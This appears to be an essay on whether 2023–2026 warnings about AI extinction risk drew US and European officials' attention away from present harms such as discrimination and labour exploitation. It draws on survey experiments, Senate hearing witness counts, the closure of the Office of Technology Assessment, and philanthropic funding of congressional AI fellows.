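An accurate warning can still do damage if it takes officials' attention away from something more urgent. In 2023, many researchers who study discrimination and working conditions thought warnings about losing control of AI were doing this. Survey experiments have found little sign that such warnings distract the public from other harms, and the US Senate's main events on AI gave more time to jobs, elections and privacy than to extinction. The evidence is better that officials heard from too narrow a group, but company executives took up more of the seats than authors did.

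### The complaint

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, responded on 31 March 2023 to the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. "Stochastic Parrots" is the nickname of a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru had also worked with Joy Buolamwini on the audit of face-analysis software. The four signatories agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as labelling synthetic images. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

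They also objected to the narrow range of people in the debate, and wanted it to include immigrants who face automated border checks, workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output, artists and gig workers, as well as technology executives and academics.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints each side makes about the other. Critics of the extinction warnings say the people behind them have been better at recruiting students and getting allies into influential jobs. People who fear extinction answer that working only on present harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Anyone who puts the chance near zero will think a committee wastes any time it spends on the subject, even if it also spends many hours on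 discrimination. The paper also points out that the two sides support many of the same policies.

The most common defence is the title of an online essay, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. A senator who starts to worry about extinction may become more interested in AI generally, and may spend less time on farm subsidies rather than on discrimination by AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't answer Gebru, because a risk can deserve some attention and still get too much.

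### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

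The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from those of people who read nothing.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| How much immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
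| How likely immediate harms are (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If warnings of extinction distracted people from other harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only the −0.42 from May is. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not reappear in a larger sample a month later. In June, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

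The experiment is good evidence of how people react to a few headlines, but it is a weak test of the complaint that extinction warnings push other harms aside. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a committee that spends hearing days on one danger has fewer left for the others. The experiment also didn't test the effect of months of such headlines.

Campaigners have struggled to keep the public's attention on extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for groups that want people to engage with AI policy, concluded that messages about existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization". Concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If warnings of extinction don't hold people's attention, they probably aren't drawing much of it away from other subjects. However, both studies came before the break-ins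 and Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026, which brought warnings of extinction to far more people.

### What officials spent their time on

Nobody has run a similar experiment on officials, so the best available evidence is what they wrote and what they put on their agendas.

In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues sorted 74 newspaper opinion articles about AI, published up to October 2023, by the kind of risk they emphasised. Eleven were mainly about long-term or existential risks, 31 about near-term ones such as bias and disinformation, and 32 about neither. After ChatGPT came out, articles on near-term risks increased much faster than articles on long-term ones. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and most of the politicians' articles weren't about risk at all. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written an article in the sample whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides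 the real problems", so a colleague classified it. Warnings of extinction did not take over the Swedish debate, but the study can't show whether there would have been more articles on bias without them.

In Washington, one of Chuck Schumer's nine Senate forums was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, including one devoted entirely to journalism and another to election deepfakes, but none to extinction. In the second half of 2023, members of both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and transparency. Biden's executive order had sections on discrimination as well as on dangerous models.

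Britain's summit at Bletchley Park better supports the complaint. Three of the four discussions of risk on its first day were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered subjects from elections to fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with those subjects. Ministers later told the AI Security Institute not to focus on bias, but they wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security, so fear of extinction doesn't explain that decision well.

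Funding for research on present harms also continued. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations made new grants to Buolamwini's organisation, and Ford also gave one to Gebru's. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest.

A study of Blumenthal's Senate hearings suggests that promises of AI's benefits, rather than warnings of extinction, were pushing harms aside. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined 15 hours of testimony and found three ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. In her view, the promise of benefits made present harms seem an acceptable trade-off. Blumenthal himself said he didn't think a pause would happen, and compared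 AI to a gold rush.

Leach chose representative examples and did not count how often each idea came up, so her study can't show which was most common. She also uses Stuart Russell's estimate that general AI could be worth $14 quadrillion as an example of praise for the technology, although Russell was explaining why companies would find it hard to stop. But if she is right about the hearings, optimism did more than fear to keep senators from dealing with discrimination and exploitation.

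### Who testified

Leach also lists the 21 people who testified at the six hearings. They can be compared with the witnesses in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, in which Ban, Park and You classified the employers of more than 700,000 witnesses who appeared before Congress between 1960 and 2018.

| Witnesses | Six AI hearings, 2023–2024 | All hearings, 1960–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 11 (52%) | 17% |
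| Universities and think tanks | 7 (33%) | 8% |
| Federal, state and local government | 1 (5%) | 36% |
| Trade unions | 0 | 2% |
| Others | 2 (10%) | 37% |

Eight of the 11 business witnesses came from technology companies and three from the media. The two "others" were Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google and had signed Gebru's statement, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee. Several of the academics had ties to industry too.

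The percentages are rough because they cover only 21 witnesses before one subcommittee. But academics, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, made up a larger share of the witnesses than researchers normally do. The biggest shortfall was in government witnesses. The only one was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who runs elections. The subcommittee heard from none of the officials who enforce laws on discrimination, wages or consumer fraud, though they could have told senators about harms they were already investigating.

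The Senate forums drew a wider range of people. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests over the nine sessions, including trade unionists, civil society representatives, academics, executives and investors. The first session attracted the most criticism. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* found only three researchers, ethicists or advocates on the guest list, and one of them was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Schumer called the participants "diverse", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. He had a point, since the heads of the main American union federation and two civil rights organisations attended, but the camera crews were waiting for Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

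### The office that Congress closed

Deborah Raji, one of the three, had tested face-analysis software with Buolamwini. She suspected that officials wrongly assumed campaigners and academics knew less about the technology than executives did. Officials have had few ways to check such assumptions since 1995, when Congress lost its own technology experts.

The Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 staff, who wrote reports for congressional committees on subjects from nuclear war to genetic engineering. The new Republican majority stopped paying for it in 1995 and cut the committees' own staff at the same time. Ban and colleagues measured what happened next:

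1. They picked out the two House committees that had relied on the office most, those on energy and on science. These had requested 55 reports in about five years, while the committee on small business had requested one.
2. They compared how the two committees' choice of witnesses changed after 1995 with how it changed in committees that had hardly used the office. This removes any trend that affected all of them.
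3. In the two committees, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24 percent relative to the others.

The committees did not invite more outside researchers to replace the ones they had lost. The most likely explanation is that they needed knowledgeable staff to find researchers, judge their work and prepare members to question them.

That helps explain why famous authors get invited, though no study has tested this directly. An aide who can't judge an argument about reinforcement learning can still see who wrote the bestseller, won the prize or runs the company. Fisher and Severini cite research showing that people without technical knowledge rely on metaphors and on signals from prominent figures. They also think politicians defer to AI experts on questions that aren't technical. Judging whether AI will transform society depends partly on knowing how earlier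 technologies spread, and a computer scientist has no special authority on that. Geoffrey Hinton has attributed part of his pessimism to being "mildly depressed". By this reasoning, a historian or a labour economist would have had as good a claim to an invitation as Sam Altman.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for this in 2019, but Congress never provided the money. That year the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team that does some of the same work. Congress still needed help understanding technology in September 2026, when a senior Democrat supported a select committee on AI because it would spare other members' staff from having to learn the subject.

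### Fellows and lobbyists

Private funders have filled part of the gap. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which Bostrom's book had helped persuade to work on AI, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Schumer's three closest colleagues on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of defence, state and homeland security.

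A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government, and scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since 1973. Critics told Politico that the AI fellows created a conflict of interest, and feared that they would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict companies now.

Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helps to fund. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that fellows answer to the offices they join. Even if so, a programme can influence policy through the people it selects without instructing them, and Peter Haas would have seen these fellows as carriers of ideas. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the programme to donors, reports that every fellow who has finished it has stayed in policy or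 public service.

Open Philanthropy had also spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). Some of the money went to think tanks that wanted limits on advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports to China. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement and also received money from Open Philanthropy, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

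The companies had been lobbying for much longer. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million lobbying the US federal government in 2022. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the companies were also lobbying about taxes, privacy and competition, while Open Philanthropy had been spending on AI since 2015 and much of its money paid for research. But Open Philanthropy spent an average of roughly $40 million a year on work in many countries, well below what the five companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022.

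The fellows' effect on policy is hard to see in what their senators did next. In their roadmap with Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young asked for far more research money but left most regulation to committees, an approach that could also have suited a technology company. Blumenthal proposed licensing the most powerful models, as people worried about extinction wanted, but Altman had already backed that idea.
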